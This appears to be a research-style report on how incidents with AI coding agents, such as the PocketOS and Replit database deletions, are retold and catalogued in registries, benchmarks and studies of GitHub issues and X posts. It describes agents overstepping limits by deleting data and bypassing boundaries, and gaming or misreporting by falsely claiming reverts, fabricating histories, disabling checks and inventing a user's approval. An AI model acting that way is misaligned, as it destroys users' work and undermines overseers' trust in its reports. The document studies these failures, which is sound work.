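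Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) changed the task the agent was given. It reports that the agent misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources", a quoted phrase that does not appear in Crane's post. It later quotes the agent telling Crane, "you never asked me to delete anything." Clearer instructions might have saved the database if the agent misread an ambiguous order, but there was no order to clarify if nobody asked for a deletion. The article also says the agent bypassed a "soft delete", a deletion that the user can undo for a time. Crane's post doesn't mention one, but Abdelwahab's explanation partly supports the claim, because the dashboard had such a delay and the agent's request avoided it.

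*The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), published in September, has the agent find an AWS key instead of the Railway token Crane describes. Crane also describes a single request, but in this version the agent deletes the database, then searches for the backups and deletes those too. The added search makes the agent seem more determined than it was and hides the design fault in Railway's backups.

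Some retellings also make smaller errors about what the agent deleted and about the companies involved. The Freedom of the Press Foundation writes that the agent deleted production code, but Crane lost a database. The Verge writes that the token gave access through "Railway's API for AI agents". Crane's agent used Railway's ordinary API, the interface through which programs send requests to the service. Railway's separate connection for agents, which Crane also criticises, played no part in the deletion. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says that Anthropic operates Cursor, whereas Crane describes Cursor as a separate product that ran Anthropic's model.

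Mallett also reports a 30-hour outage, and so does the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents. The number probably comes from Crane's remark that Railway still had not given him an answer more than 30 hours after the deletion. Crane doesn't say how long the service was down. By the time he wrote, he had restored the old backup and his customers were working again.

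Reports of the recovery differ partly because they date from different days. Crane's long post says the recent reservations are gone, but on 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back with "all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says the data was recovered "apparently in full". Mallett reports the recovery but also quotes Crane's earlier statement that the reservations "are gone", without saying that it was out of date. The OECD entry refers to "significant data loss". PocketOS was probably without three months of data for a few days before getting it back, although the claim that nothing is missing comes from Railway.

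The OECD's summary, which it labels as AI-generated, says that the agent misinterpreted its task and deleted "all backups", although Crane had one that was three months old. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* has a more careful summary, which uses "reportedly", limits the loss to "volume-level backups" and mentions the recovery.

Reading the original account avoids most of these errors, but Crane's post contains at least one itself. He writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited to one environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to a single project, or to one environment within it, and that Crane's token had the widest access available. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious. Before he replied, some Hacker News commenters had concluded from Crane's post that limited tokens did not exist.

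### Horror stories as sales material

Smith's article centers on an interview with Archit Lohokare, chief executive of AppViewX, which sells tools for managing the credentials of machines and agents. Lohokare argues that a company should control an agent's actions instead of relying on the model to follow rules. Crane argues much the same, and the PocketOS case supports them, since written rules did not stop the deletion. Smith claims that AppViewX's product would have prevented the loss by flagging the AWS key or blocking the deletion before it reached AWS. The product could have done neither at PocketOS, because there was no AWS key and the request went to Railway. A buyer would need to ask whether the product also covers tokens from a small hosting company.

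In Lohokare's other example, somebody asked an agent for a sample database, and the agent copied real customer data into a place where the whole team could see it. The story is plausible but harder to check, because Lohokare doesn't name the company, date or product.

Railway also used the PocketOS deletion to promote its products. After explaining the deletion, Abdelwahab recommends the company's own agent, its command-line tool and its connection for outside agents. He says the connection offers only a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue." The connection uses short-lived access, which would have removed one cause of the deletion, the long-lived token in a file. But an agent can still choose the wrong target with a permitted tool.

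Abdelwahab writes that Railway's own agent holds destructive changes for the user to review. In the Hacker News discussion, a user called momento described asking that agent to enlarge a database's volume. The agent replied that the change was staged and ready to deploy. Momento reported then finding the data gone and the volume moving from Europe to the United States. The comment includes part of the chat but nothing that confirms what happened to the volume. It is a separate practitioner report, which anyone who collects only posts and articles will miss.

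### Asking developers directly

In the week of Crane's post, the C++ expert Herb Sutter asked his blog readers in *Poll* whether they had seen AI agents do harm. People at various companies had been telling him about agents that escaped the vendor's sandbox, a closed area meant to contain them, or acted after being explicitly told to do nothing. He had also heard about agents deleting production data, causing other outages and writing very insecure code. Many of these stories probably never became public posts.

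The poll was anonymous, which removes much of the embarrassment and some of the risk of trouble with an employer. Voters could report harm they had seen themselves, harm an eyewitness had told them about, or no harm. They could see the current results after voting, and Sutter later posted a snapshot.

The percentages show what share of Sutter's voters knew of some harm, but they don't measure how often agents cause it. Anyone who came across the blog could vote, and its readers are mainly interested in C++. Ten colleagues who all knew of one deleted database could cast ten votes for it. Sutter also listed the harms and linked to Crane's post before asking his question, which may have attracted people with a similar story.

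In *Ask HN*, a Hacker News post, terabytest asked whether anyone could show that agents produce more value than future repair work, in code that a responsible engineer would approve. Terabytest had spent a weekend building a pet-feeding app with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The first version was surprisingly good, but fixing its bugs kept creating others, and terabytest gave up. The post received 454 points.

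Several replies warned that companies pay people to praise AI tools. One user wrote that a company had offered him $200 to post on Hacker News about a new version of an "agentic coding platform", and that he had declined. This is one person's word, but it gives a reason to distrust enthusiastic posts from strangers.

Success stories can also lose important details. Another commenter recalled a principal engineer at Google who had posted that Claude Code did in an hour what a team could not do in a year. Two days later, after the claim had caused alarm, readers learned that the team had built several versions during that year, that the agent had received what the team had learned, and that it had produced only a "toy" version.

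Some successes stay private, too. A user called closewith wrote that his company made a lot of money from software written largely by language models and had cut projects from a planned one or two years to months. He said the company never mentioned AI to clients or in public, to avoid inviting competition.

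## How accounts are gathered into catalogues

Momento's account of a lost Railway volume is one comment in a Hacker News discussion. Anyone who wants to compare it with similar losses has to search for each account. A catalogue, meaning any organised collection of incident records, is supposed to save readers that work. Its keepers have to decide which events to include, what evidence to ask for, and whether two posts describe the same event. Volunteers keep lists of stories, editors and researchers check cases for registers, and a research group in London has used language models to search X.

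### Volunteer lists

When AI Fails is a small web project about the "funny, interesting, and sometimes outright stupid ways in which AI can fail". Anyone can propose a case through a pull request, which the project's owner accepts or rejects. The page sets no standard of proof for submissions. The project covers AI mistakes in general, so it could include a chatbot's silly answer as well as a deleted database.

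AI Coding Horrors is closer to this report's subject. *The Reality of AI-Assisted Coding*, by cratermoon, describes it as a collection of real stories about high bills, leaked secrets and broken apps. In a July 2025 Hacker News thread about the site, copied on the mirror site frontpage, one user quoted some favourite entries, including "AI did my taxes: Why I might be going to prison." That entry may well be a joke, and readers can't check it from the title alone.

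Another user asked whether the entry about `rm -rf ~/`, a command that deletes a person's home directory, was satire, and nobody in the thread could say. Five months later, Willison published the case of the Mac user whose log contained a deletion command ending in `~/`. A volunteer who sorts entries by plausibility will throw out some true stories because they sound absurd.

The site StupidLLM gives each failure a number, called a STUPID-ID, in imitation of CVE, the public numbering system for software security flaws. In May 2026 it listed 24 incidents involving ten agents. People who report an incident give the agent's name, what they asked it to do, what it did and how bad the result was. The site claims to verify every incident against source evidence, but it describes links to posts or code only as helpful for verification and doesn't explain what happens to reports without a link.

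Each entry also gets a severity score from 0 to 10. On StupidLLM's published scale, lost data or a production outage scores 9 or 10, damage that takes hours to fix scores 7 or 8, and a minor annoyance scores 3 or less. The score therefore depends heavily on the precautions the victim had taken. For the same mistake by the agent, Ines's 640 deleted bookings would score 9 or 10 if she had no backup, and perhaps 7 if she restored last night's copy.

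The entries are also mixed. The same list includes a security weakness in Claude Code that might have harmed nobody, a set of deleted migration files, and a pointless "Hello!" page that the coding agent Devin added to a medical site. One entry is titled "Amazon AI coding agent mistake blamed on human employees". If it refers to the Kiro outage, the title favours one side of a dispute that Amazon's public statements leave open. The site offers rankings of agents by "failure rates" without a count of successful sessions. Its front page shows the latest incidents without dates, so visitors cannot tell whether anyone still updates the site.

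These lists are still useful for learning what might go wrong, because an entry only has to describe something that could happen. But anyone who wants to count or compare entries needs to know that each is a separate event and that somebody has looked at the evidence.

### The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harms from every kind of AI system. Its *About* page names aviation and road safety as models because both fields keep central records of what went wrong. Anyone can submit a report, and *AI Incident Database*, an overview by the non-profit Partnership on AI, calls the collection crowdsourced. Editors then apply guidelines they have developed over several years.

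The AI Incident Database separates incidents from reports. An incident is a numbered event, and the articles and posts about it are reports filed under that number, so ten articles about one deletion add one incident. The editors also group "variants", which the database defines as cases with the same causes, harms and AI system as a known incident. This keeps the list readable, but a user who counts incident numbers will miss repeats. Coding agents delete databases in rather similar ways, so such a count could miss many of their failures.

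The AI Incident Database lists the DataTalks.Club deletion as *Incident 1424*, with two reports. One of them, *Report 7027*, is Grigorev's own newsletter post, so a reader can go straight from the summary to the first-hand account. The short summary includes the step that mattered most, the return of an outdated state file before the destroy command ran. It describes the 2.5 years of data as being in jeopardy and adds that AWS reportedly restored a copy.

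The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and of hazards, which are situations that could lead to harm. According to Kumar and colleagues, the monitor groups news articles and attaches labels for the kind of harm, its severity, the people affected and the place. A program writes the summaries. The OECD's entry on the DataTalks.Club case, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), reports that Grigorev lost two and a half years of data. The entry is dated 7 March, more than a week after AWS restored the database, and its summary mentions neither the recovery nor the state file.

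The automatic labels can also be wrong. PocketOS manages car rentals, but its OECD entry lists "Real estate" among the industries affected. The summary calls the company a "rental management platform", which the labelling program probably classified as housing. Anyone searching the monitor for vehicle hire incidents would miss one of the best-known cases of the year.

Both summaries leave out a detail that another Terraform user could act on. Fortune reports that Grigorev had removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion. The OECD's summary refers only to "insufficient safeguards", without specifying them.

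Errors in one catalogue can also carry over into others that draw on it. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that takes incidents from the AI Incident Database, classifies them by type of risk and rates the severity of the harm. The project makes it easier to find patterns in the database, but its charts cannot include events that the database's editors never entered.

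### How the Agent Incident Registry admits a record

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry because general catalogues don't consistently record how an agent came to do harm. For example, the AI Incident Database's classifications for autonomy and causes are optional, and some entries lack them. The registry requires the same fields in every record, and its staff mark a field as unknown when the source doesn't provide the information.

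The work began with a search of 17 channels, including other incident databases, security advisories, disclosures by vendors and independent researchers, reports about coding agents and browsers, academic papers, the press, and records from courts and regulators. The search produced 602 candidates.

Many candidates described the same event as another. A program proposed a match when two candidates shared an identifier, source or quotation, had the same vendor and date, or had similar titles. A human curator reviewed every proposed match and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. The published files show which candidates went into each record, so readers who disagree with a merger can recount.

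The team admitted a record only if it could retrieve at least one source and quote a sentence from it word for word. It preferred original sources, such as a vendor's statement or a court document. If only a second-hand report was available, the team could still admit the record with medium confidence, as it did for 30 of the 487. The September case of the 48,000 files would have to rely on second-hand reports, because the developer's Reddit post has disappeared and the press reports remain. The team put another 52 leads without a retrievable source in a separate file and left them out of all statistics.

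Enkrypt AI describes the entries on its public website, the *Agent Incident Registry*, as "Verified agent incidents." "Verified" means only that the team has found the claim in a source. Outsiders can submit a source with a sentence on what the agent did, and the same rule applies to their submissions. Each record has a permanent number, so two people who cite AIR-2025-0061 are referring to the same event.

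Each record is classified separately by how the event became public, who or what acted, and whether a real party suffered harm. The first classification has 110 records of attacks or attempts seen in real use, 92 of failures without an attacker, 199 of weaknesses disclosed to or through a vendor, and 86 of researchers' demonstrations. An agent acted in 380 of the 487 records. The AI system was the target in 69, a person acted on its output in 36, and a researcher only got a response from the system in the other two.

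In this registry, demonstrations are usually harmless and real-world events usually harmful, but five records show why the curator couldn't rely on that pattern. In one research demonstration, the researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented. In another case, which was disclosed to a vendor, Microsoft's Copilot had already returned private code and working passwords from its cache. Kumar and colleagues count both as realised harm. Conversely, a near miss is classed as a failure even though it caused no harm.

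The labels were checked less than the sources. One curator assigned or settled them all, and a second person then reviewed all 487 records with the curator's labels in view. This review would catch slips, but it cannot show whether two people working separately would have chosen the same labels, so Kumar and colleagues report no measure of agreement.

Some of the registry's fields are nearly empty because the original accounts lack the information, and even curators who insist on good evidence can't add what Crane or Lemkin left out. The access that the agent's tools had is unknown for all 487 records. For 390 records, the sources don't show whether a safeguard held.

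Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which gives it an interest in what the registry collects and how the staff code it. They also use the registry as a source of ideas for their own method of testing agents with simulated attacks. They planned a way for people to request corrections independently of the employer, but it was not yet working when they froze the data on 5 September 2026. Readers can use the open files and quotations to check individual records, but these are less useful for detecting bias in the search because they leave out any events it missed.

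### A benchmark compared with the registry

Researchers can use a catalogue to check whether laboratory tests cover the failures that people report. Kumar and colleagues tried this with InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark for prompt injection. Its 1,054 tests cover every pairing of 17 tools that a user might call and 62 malicious instructions. In each test, the user makes an ordinary request, and the tool's reply contains an instruction planted by an attacker.

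To make the comparison, the team matched each of the benchmark's tools to the type of product in which it would appear. This matching assigned 434 tests to office assistants, 434 to agents that use a web browser, and 186 to coding agents. The benchmark therefore covers three of the registry's twelve product categories. The matching involves some judgement, since all 1,054 tests actually run in one general-purpose program.

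The more important gap is that every InjecAgent test involves an attacker, whereas 92 failures in the registry did not. An agent could pass all 1,054 tests and still delete Ines's bookings, because none of them gives it a settings file that points to the wrong database. To cover her case, a tester would need to vary conditions such as the state of the system, the agent's permissions and the chance of recovery, without putting malicious instructions in the text the agent reads.

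InjecAgent was designed to measure only prompt injection, so the comparison gives reason not to treat a high score on such a benchmark as evidence that an agent is safe to run. The comparison covers only this benchmark in detail. Kumar and colleagues also describe AgentDojo and AgentHarm, which test attacks and harmful requests, but neither would fill the gap. They add that the number of records of a given type should not decide how many tests it gets, because the records show only what people disclosed.

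### Searching X for transcripts

Registers depend heavily on published articles, advisories and papers. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) instead drew directly on users' posts. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, and the UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund funded the study. They wanted to know whether a behaviour that researchers had produced in experiments also occurs in ordinary use.

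They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning that the AI system works towards something its user or developer doesn't want and hides this. Their counts use a much wider term, "scheming-related", which also includes cases that meet only one of these conditions, such as an agent openly doing something the user didn't want.

They collected posts from X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 and filtered them in four stages.

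| Stage | What got through | Posts or incidents left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Posts with an AI term, a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and an image or a link to a shared chat | 3,391,950 posts |
| Pre-screening | Posts that a cheap language model did not dismiss as unrelated | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Posts to which Claude Opus 4.6 gave at least 5 points out of 9 | 895 posts |
| Merging | One entry for each event | 698 incidents |

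The search words included "rogue", "lie", "delete" and "without asking", along with expressions of shock such as "yikes" and a skull emoji. A developer who posted a screenshot and wrote "Claude Code removed my photos folder this morning" would probably not have appeared in the results unless they had added the skull. The requirement for an image or chat link excludes unsupported claims, but it also excludes honest reports from people who didn't take a screenshot.

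The pre-screening model was instructed to let a post through when in doubt, so the 183,420 posts are only candidates. The scoring model, by contrast, was instructed to choose the lower of two scores when uncertain and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. It considered text and images together and gave low scores to jokes, advertising and cases in which the user had deliberately provoked the behaviour. A score of 5 meant that scheming or something related was a better explanation than a mundane one, although the evidence might be partial, the behaviour minor or the post slightly suspect. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5 and only 30 scored more than 6.

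The only incident with 8 points involved matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. An agent proposed a change to the code, a volunteer maintainer rejected it, and the agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. The maintainer wrote about the incident himself. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which contained no request to do anything like this. In a lower-scoring incident, a user reported that Claude had made up a message approving a website's deployment, deployed the site, and then attributed the message to the user. If the screenshot is genuine, that case fits the ordinary meaning of scheming fairly well.

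The DataTalks.Club deletion is one of the 698, but it fits badly in a collection of schemes because the agent openly announced the command to Grigorev beforehand. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe the deletion as a "single misaligned action" and concede that poor understanding may explain the database deletions better than a hidden aim does. Their dataset is therefore more useful as a record of agents acting against their users' wishes than as a record of scheming.

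To check the scoring, two expert reviewers rated 52 posts using the same rules. The researchers compared the ratings using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and that penalises large differences more than small ones. The reviewers scored 0.70 against each other. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of nine models tested, scored 0.77 against the reviewers' combined rating. This is somewhat reassuring, but the team picked the 52 posts to include each behaviour of interest, so those behaviours were probably more common in the sample than among the full 183,420 posts. The team also used the same posts to choose the model and to report how well it did, which tends to inflate the best model's score.

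Agreement on a score doesn't establish that a screenshot is real. Anyone can edit a screenshot, and the scoring model could only assess whether it looked plausible. Links to shared chats are hard to fake because the AI company hosts the conversation. The team researched the background of some incidents but did not contact everyone who posted. They compare their data to Yellow Card, the British scheme in which patients report side effects of medicines. A single report to the scheme may be wrong, but many together can draw attention to a problem.

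The last stage merged posts about the same event. A program first grouped posts whose summaries had similar wording, which reduced the 895 posts to 809 groups. It then joined groups that named the same product and the same action, such as Claude and deleted data, if they fell within 60 days of each other and shared some wording, leaving 690 groups. This worked well for the biggest story, in which an agent deleted hundreds of Summer Yue's emails while ignoring her orders to stop. The program merged 112 posts about it into one incident. It also grouped eight posts about Grigorev's database.

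The program sometimes merged separate incidents. It treated six people's reports that Claude had deleted something, including a phone app's folder, a set of user accounts and far too many bookmarks, as one incident. A review of all groups with three or more posts separated these reports, and other corrections brought the total to 698. The paper describes this review as manual, but its software list names Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it. The review also treated time spans inconsistently. It kept together 11 posts about a deleted home directory that spanned 90 days, but counted a span above 60 days as a reason to split other groups.

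Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of the incidents found in their search, which they interpret as under-representation. Some of the difference must come from the entry rules, since the database's editors look for harm and group similar cases as variants, whereas the search can include a minor act of disobedience with a screenshot. The search still found events that no journalist had written about, and it could in principle find them within minutes.

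### The monthly counts and the record of July 2026

The study's main comparison is between its first month, with 65 incidents, and its last, with 319. Incidents grew by a factor of 4.9, while the number of posts that passed pre-screening grew by a factor of only 1.7. According to the study, new models, more use of agents or different posting habits could each explain the rise in incidents.

The study's first and last "months" are 32-day periods, from 12 October to 12 November and from 9 February to 12 March. The centre's Loss of Control Observatory later reported 306 incidents for July 2026, a figure that circulated as a record. July can be the highest calendar month even though the study counted 319 incidents in its last period, because that period combines 20 days of February with 12 days of March.

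The study's last 32 days averaged 10.0 incidents a day, and July averaged 9.9 (306 incidents in 31 days). So the July figure, even if it is a record, is not evidence of a further rise since the spring. The comparison is valid only if the observatory still searched the same platform with the same words, scored posts with the same model and kept the cut-off at 5 points. A newer model that gave slightly higher scores could add dozens of incidents, since most of the original 698 scored exactly 5.

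### One Replit deletion in all three kinds of catalogue

Lemkin's lost database appears on a volunteer list, in the registers and in the search of X. The evidence for the volunteer list, AI Coding Horrors, comes from the Hacker News thread of July 2025, where a user quoted an agent's apology for ignoring a code freeze and for "a catastrophic failure on my part". The quoted apology is almost certainly the Replit agent's answer to Lemkin. The list had the story within days and preserved the agent's words, which are the least reliable evidence of what happened.

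The AI Incident Database's *LLM-integrated code assistants* page lists the event as Incident 1152, dated 18 July 2025, with five reports that readers can compare. The incident's title includes the qualifier "Reportedly" but ends with "Loss of Production Data", so someone who reads only the title will not learn that Lemkin got the data back.

Kumar and colleagues' record, AIR-2025-0061, has more about the agent. They label it semi-autonomous because it ran several damaging commands without approval for each one, during a task that Lemkin had given it. They also label the harm as realised. Readers can use these labels to find similar cases, such as other agents that had a user's task and too much freedom in carrying it out. The record doesn't show what the agent's access allowed, because that field is blank throughout the registry, and the labels cannot describe the nine days of work before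 the deletion.

The search of X began collecting posts in October, three months after Replit deleted a production database, but people were still posting about the deletion. One post, dated 21 October, says the database held more than 1,200 executives' records and was deleted during a code freeze. Another, dated 21 December, reports the deletion again. The program had grouped both with three other posts about Replit. The group spanned 93 days, which the reviewers decided was too long for one event, so they recorded all five posts as separate incidents.

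That correction was partly right, because the group also contained a report from 29 December about a different loss, in which Replit wiped a codebase during a test run. But the fifth post, from January, was a follow-up to that report, and another was a round-up of several agents' failures. The study counted each of the five posts as a separate incident, although together they covered only two deletions and a round-up. Lemkin's database, which the agent deleted in July, seems to account for two of the 698 incidents that the study dates between October and March.

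## Which failure modes developers' reports describe

Lemkin's posts about one lost database describe several failure modes. The agent ignored a code freeze, deleted live data and wrongly told him that he could not get the data back. To find out which modes recur, researchers have to read many reports and label them by the same rules. Al Hasan and Biswas did this with issues that users filed on GitHub, which hosts the code and issue trackers of many software projects.

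### From 16,586 issues to 547 failures

The researchers collected 16,586 issues from the trackers of 13 products and models, including Claude Code. Many issues on such trackers concern something other than agent failures, such as a failed installation or a feature request. Three language models screened the issues by majority vote, which left 789 candidates. The first author and two other readers then reviewed these by hand and removed set-up errors, feature requests presented as safety concerns, and ordinary bugs with no operational effect. This left 547 failures, about 3% of the issues collected.

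The screening probably missed some real failures because Al Hasan and Biswas preferred excluding a real case to including a false one. They acknowledge that poorly documented incidents may be under-represented. For example, the language models might have rejected a report containing only "it deleted my folder again".

The researchers used open coding, developing the labels as they read instead of fixing them all beforehand. The first author began with failure types from published research, then read 118 issues and added types that the research lacked. Two other people learned the labels on 100 issues, then independently labelled sets of 30 and 39 issues. Their agreement with the first author was 0.93 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect. The three then labelled the remaining issues and discussed each disagreement until they agreed. The final list has 33 failure types.

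The perfect agreement on 39 issues mainly shows that the first author could teach the labels to two colleagues. It is weak evidence that the rare types were labelled reliably, since some occur only once or twice in all 547 issues. The paper also gives no separate agreement figures for severity or causes, which take more judgement to label than a deleted folder does.

### Issue 8549, labelled step by step

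One of the 547 is the Claude Code case in which the agent changed a configuration file, falsely claimed to have reverted the change, and production crashed. The developer filed it as issue 8549 and named the model as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The developer had told the agent, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code," but it edited `wrangler.toml`, which holds settings for the hosting service Cloudflare.

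That edit is labeled "constraint and instruction violation". The developer considered the prohibition clear, though one could object narrowly that a settings file is not code. Settling the question would require the full prompt, but the issue as Al Hasan and Biswas quote it contains only the one sentence.

The false claim of a revert gets a second label, "deception". The agent also wrote that `git diff`, a command that lists changes, showed none. The developer wrote that the agent "stated" this result, which suggests that the agent merely asserted it, in which case "deception" covers this claim too. If the agent had printed fake output from the command, the issue would also need the label "fabrication", which requires forged evidence.

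The crash came from an Amazon storage library that the agent had added. Al Hasan and Biswas classify the cause as a tool misconfiguration and the effect as system degradation. An emergency rollback restored the system, so the case would probably score 4 on their five-point severity scale.

### The seven most common modes

An issue can carry several labels, as 8549 does, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

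| Failure mode | Issues | Share of 547 | Research papers | What earns the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 221 | 40.4% | 2 | The agent disregards an explicit instruction |
| Destructive operation | 134 | 24.5% | 0 | It permanently deletes data, code or system files without authorisation |
| Authorisation bypass | 100 | 18.3% | 0 | It gets round an access control or permission boundary |
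| Contextual forgetting | 89 | 16.3% | 1 | It loses track of the project's state or of rules set earlier |
| Deception | 86 | 15.7% | 0 | It claims to have done or checked something, without evidence |
| Fabrication | 53 | 9.7% | 0 | It forges evidence, such as a log |
| False assurance | 50 | 9.1% | 0 | It confidently presents flawed or unchecked work as sound |

The counts don't establish Al Hasan and Biswas's claim that the top three modes account for the majority of failures. The three modes have 455 labels in total, but an issue can have more than one label, so they could cover as few as 221 issues if every deletion and every bypass also broke an instruction.

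The paper's main example of a destructive operation is an eight-hour session in which an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code and added 555 lines that did not work. The developer wrote that 23 days of work were "compromised". The paper's table of failure types describes this as "destroying 23 days of work", a stronger claim. If the developer had committed the code to git before the session, most of it could have been recovered.

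In an authorisation bypass, the agent gets round a barrier, whereas a constraint violation only requires it to ignore an instruction. In one issue, an agent that was supposed to stay inside one folder used `../`, the notation for the folder above, to reach another repository and change source files there. According to the issue's title, it then denied having done so. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in the chat, with no barrier to enforce it. A bypass therefore calls for fixing the existing barrier, while Lemkin needed one to be added.

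Al Hasan and Biswas's example of contextual forgetting is a near miss. An agent relied on a project description that was eight days out of date, concluded that a working login system was broken, and proposed deleting and rebuilding its code. When asked about it, the agent wrote that it "would have broken a working production system". Al Hasan and Biswas use this issue to illustrate lost functionality, although the user apparently lost none. Their 547 failures therefore include some cases in which no harm occurred, so the total is not a count of incidents.

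Fabrication can make a failure much harder to diagnose. One developer told an agent to keep the design of a program's data-collection code. The agent rewrote the code anyway, the program crashed, and the agent produced a false history of earlier changes to explain the crash. A developer who believed that history would look for the fault in the wrong place. In the paper's case of false assurance, an agent presented code as ready for production although it had 16 serious weaknesses that could let an attacker send commands to the database. The agent forged nothing in that case and may have had no sign that the code was unsafe.

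"Deception" is an awkward name for the label, which Al Hasan and Biswas say describes what the agent wrote and makes no claim about its intent. An agent that never received an error message from a failed command might report success in the same words as one that did. But elsewhere in the paper they write that agents "feign task completion" and mask their failures. The labels record only a claim and the lack of evidence for it, so they don't show intent.

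### Severity and the tasks involved

The severity scale combines the damage with the work needed to repair it.

| Score | Meaning | Example in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 5, critical | Immediate, irreversible harm | $2,400 wasted on cloud services |
| 4, high | Severe, but recoverable with a lot of manual work | A false git history that hides an error |
| 3, medium | Silent degradation | Security checks turned off so that tests pass |
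| 2, low | Code that is harder to maintain | Reorganising code for no good reason |
| 1, negligible | Trivial matters of style | None |

Of the 547 failures, 326 were high or critical in severity, with 176 scoring 4 and 150 scoring 5. The readers recorded system degradation in 411 issues, data loss in 170, a security breach in 101 and financial loss in 48. These figures cover only failures that people thought worth filing, and developers usually fix minor problems, such as a variable name they dislike, without filing an issue.

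Bug fixing and software setup or configuration account for over 65% of the failures. Of the study's 134 destructive operations, 77 appear under bug fixing and 65 under configuration, so at least a few issues must count under both tasks. Documentation appears in 46 failures and optimisation in 18.

Al Hasan and Biswas infer that failures are concentrated where agents have write access, the permission to change things, which is plausible because an agent that can only read files can't delete them. But they warn that their figures are not risks per task, and bug fixing may lead the list simply because developers ask for it so often. Their severity scores are slightly better evidence. High or critical scores make up 65.1% of bug-fixing failures and 68.4% of configuration failures, compared with about 60% of all failures. More than half of the documentation and optimisation failures scored 3 or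 lower.

The paper also counts what the agent did during each kind of task, but this second set of counts doesn't match the main set. It has 60 cases of fabrication in bug fixing alone, while the main set has 53 in the entire study. Perhaps the second set counts several acts in one issue separately or uses a looser definition. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so it's best not to combine the two sets.

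### Causes read off a complaint

Al Hasan and Biswas also assigned causes, again allowing several per issue. The most common is "instruction prioritisation failure" (244 issues), in which the agent puts finishing the task ahead of a restriction. The next most common are failure to recognise what is security-critical (141), false beliefs about the system (136), misconfigured tools (134) and reward exploitation (122), in which the agent satisfies a measure of success without doing the work.

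In a reported case of security blindness, a user asked an agent to find out why a service was returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the user's computer for credentials, found secrets in a settings file and put them into a test request, which exposed them in an outside service's logs. It could have asked for a test password instead. In a reported case of reward exploitation, an agent had to fix mismatched data types. It removed the errors without fixing the fault by turning the failing checks into comments, which the computer ignores, and left notes to finish the job later.

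These descriptions are useful, but the leading "cause" mostly restates the failure. Saying that an agent broke an instruction because it gave the instruction too little priority adds hardly anything. The paper also attributes the problem to the model's attention mechanism, the part of the network that weighs different pieces of the text against each other, but it is based only on public complaints, without access to the model's computation. Some of its evidence for causes is an agent's answer to an angry user, such as "I tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it," which has the same weakness as the confessions Lemkin and Crane received.

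In another issue, a developer was building a filter to stop people from registering offensive usernames, and the agent proposed removing the list of offensive words from the code. The developer chose "no" in the approval dialog, but the code disappeared anyway. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the model's safety training overrode the user's decision. The cause could equally be a fault in the dialog or in the program behind it, and the developer complained in the issue's title that Claude "acted like I said yes".

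In a sample of 15 issues, researchers attributed nine to the model and six to the program around it, a result they call preliminary. Researchers can test a suspected cause properly by recreating an incident and changing one thing at a time.

### What researchers had written about instead

The researchers also compared the issues with published work. They narrowed 68,816 papers from 22 leading conferences and journals, dated 2020 to 2025, to 185 about failures of AI-written code. Hardly any covered the failure modes most common in the issues. Ten papers covered copyright violations and six covered code that refers to nonexistent software packages, though each of these problems appears in only one issue.

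The gap exists partly because most AI coding tools until recently only suggested code, so researchers studied what could be wrong with a suggestion. The search rules account for some of the rest, because a paper had to mention code or programming in its title or summary and be mainly about generating code. The zero next to "deception" reflects a gap in research on coding agents, and Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge a broad literature on false claims by language models. A developer choosing an agent in 2025 would have found much more published safety research on copyright than on deleted files.

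### Whose agents, and whose words

Al Hasan and Biswas drew on 13 trackers, but they acknowledge that a few popular tools supply most of the material, and every issue their paper describes comes from Claude Code's tracker. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues found 14,804 issues on that tracker in roughly the same period. If Al Hasan and Biswas collected a similar number, Claude Code supplied almost nine-tenths of their 16,586 issues. The results may then describe one product and its users. They do not show that Claude Code fails more often than its competitors, some of which may have fewer issues reported on their trackers.

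Users also often leave the prompt out of an issue, because it is private or because they don't think to include it. This matters most for the label used most often, broken instructions, because a reader has to know the instruction to decide whether the agent broke it. In many issues, the only source for the instruction is what a frustrated user remembers of it. It is easier to establish that an agent deleted files, because that doesn't depend on how the user worded the request.

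The developer may not have written all of issue 8549, which refers to them as "User" and sorts the damage into headed lists, as a chatbot's summary might. Perhaps, to save time, the developer asked the agent to write up its own failures. The report would then contain the agent's account of events under a human name.

The issues are also getting old, as most come from 2025 and the mix of failures was already changing then. Contextual forgetting fell from 22 labels in September 2025 to 7 in December, while the total for all failure modes was nearly as high in December as in August. The authors suggest that newer models, which can take in more text at once, may have helped. They also count 5 labels in January 2026 as a continued decline, which may be a mistake. They consulted the issues they cite on 7 January, and if their data stop around then, 5 labels in a week would be a higher rate than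 December's.

### The same tracker, read for bugs

Zhang and colleagues used the issue trackers of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI to find out what goes wrong in the programs around the models. They studied 3,864 bug reports that had been closed by 12 December 2025, of which 2,343 concerned Claude Code.

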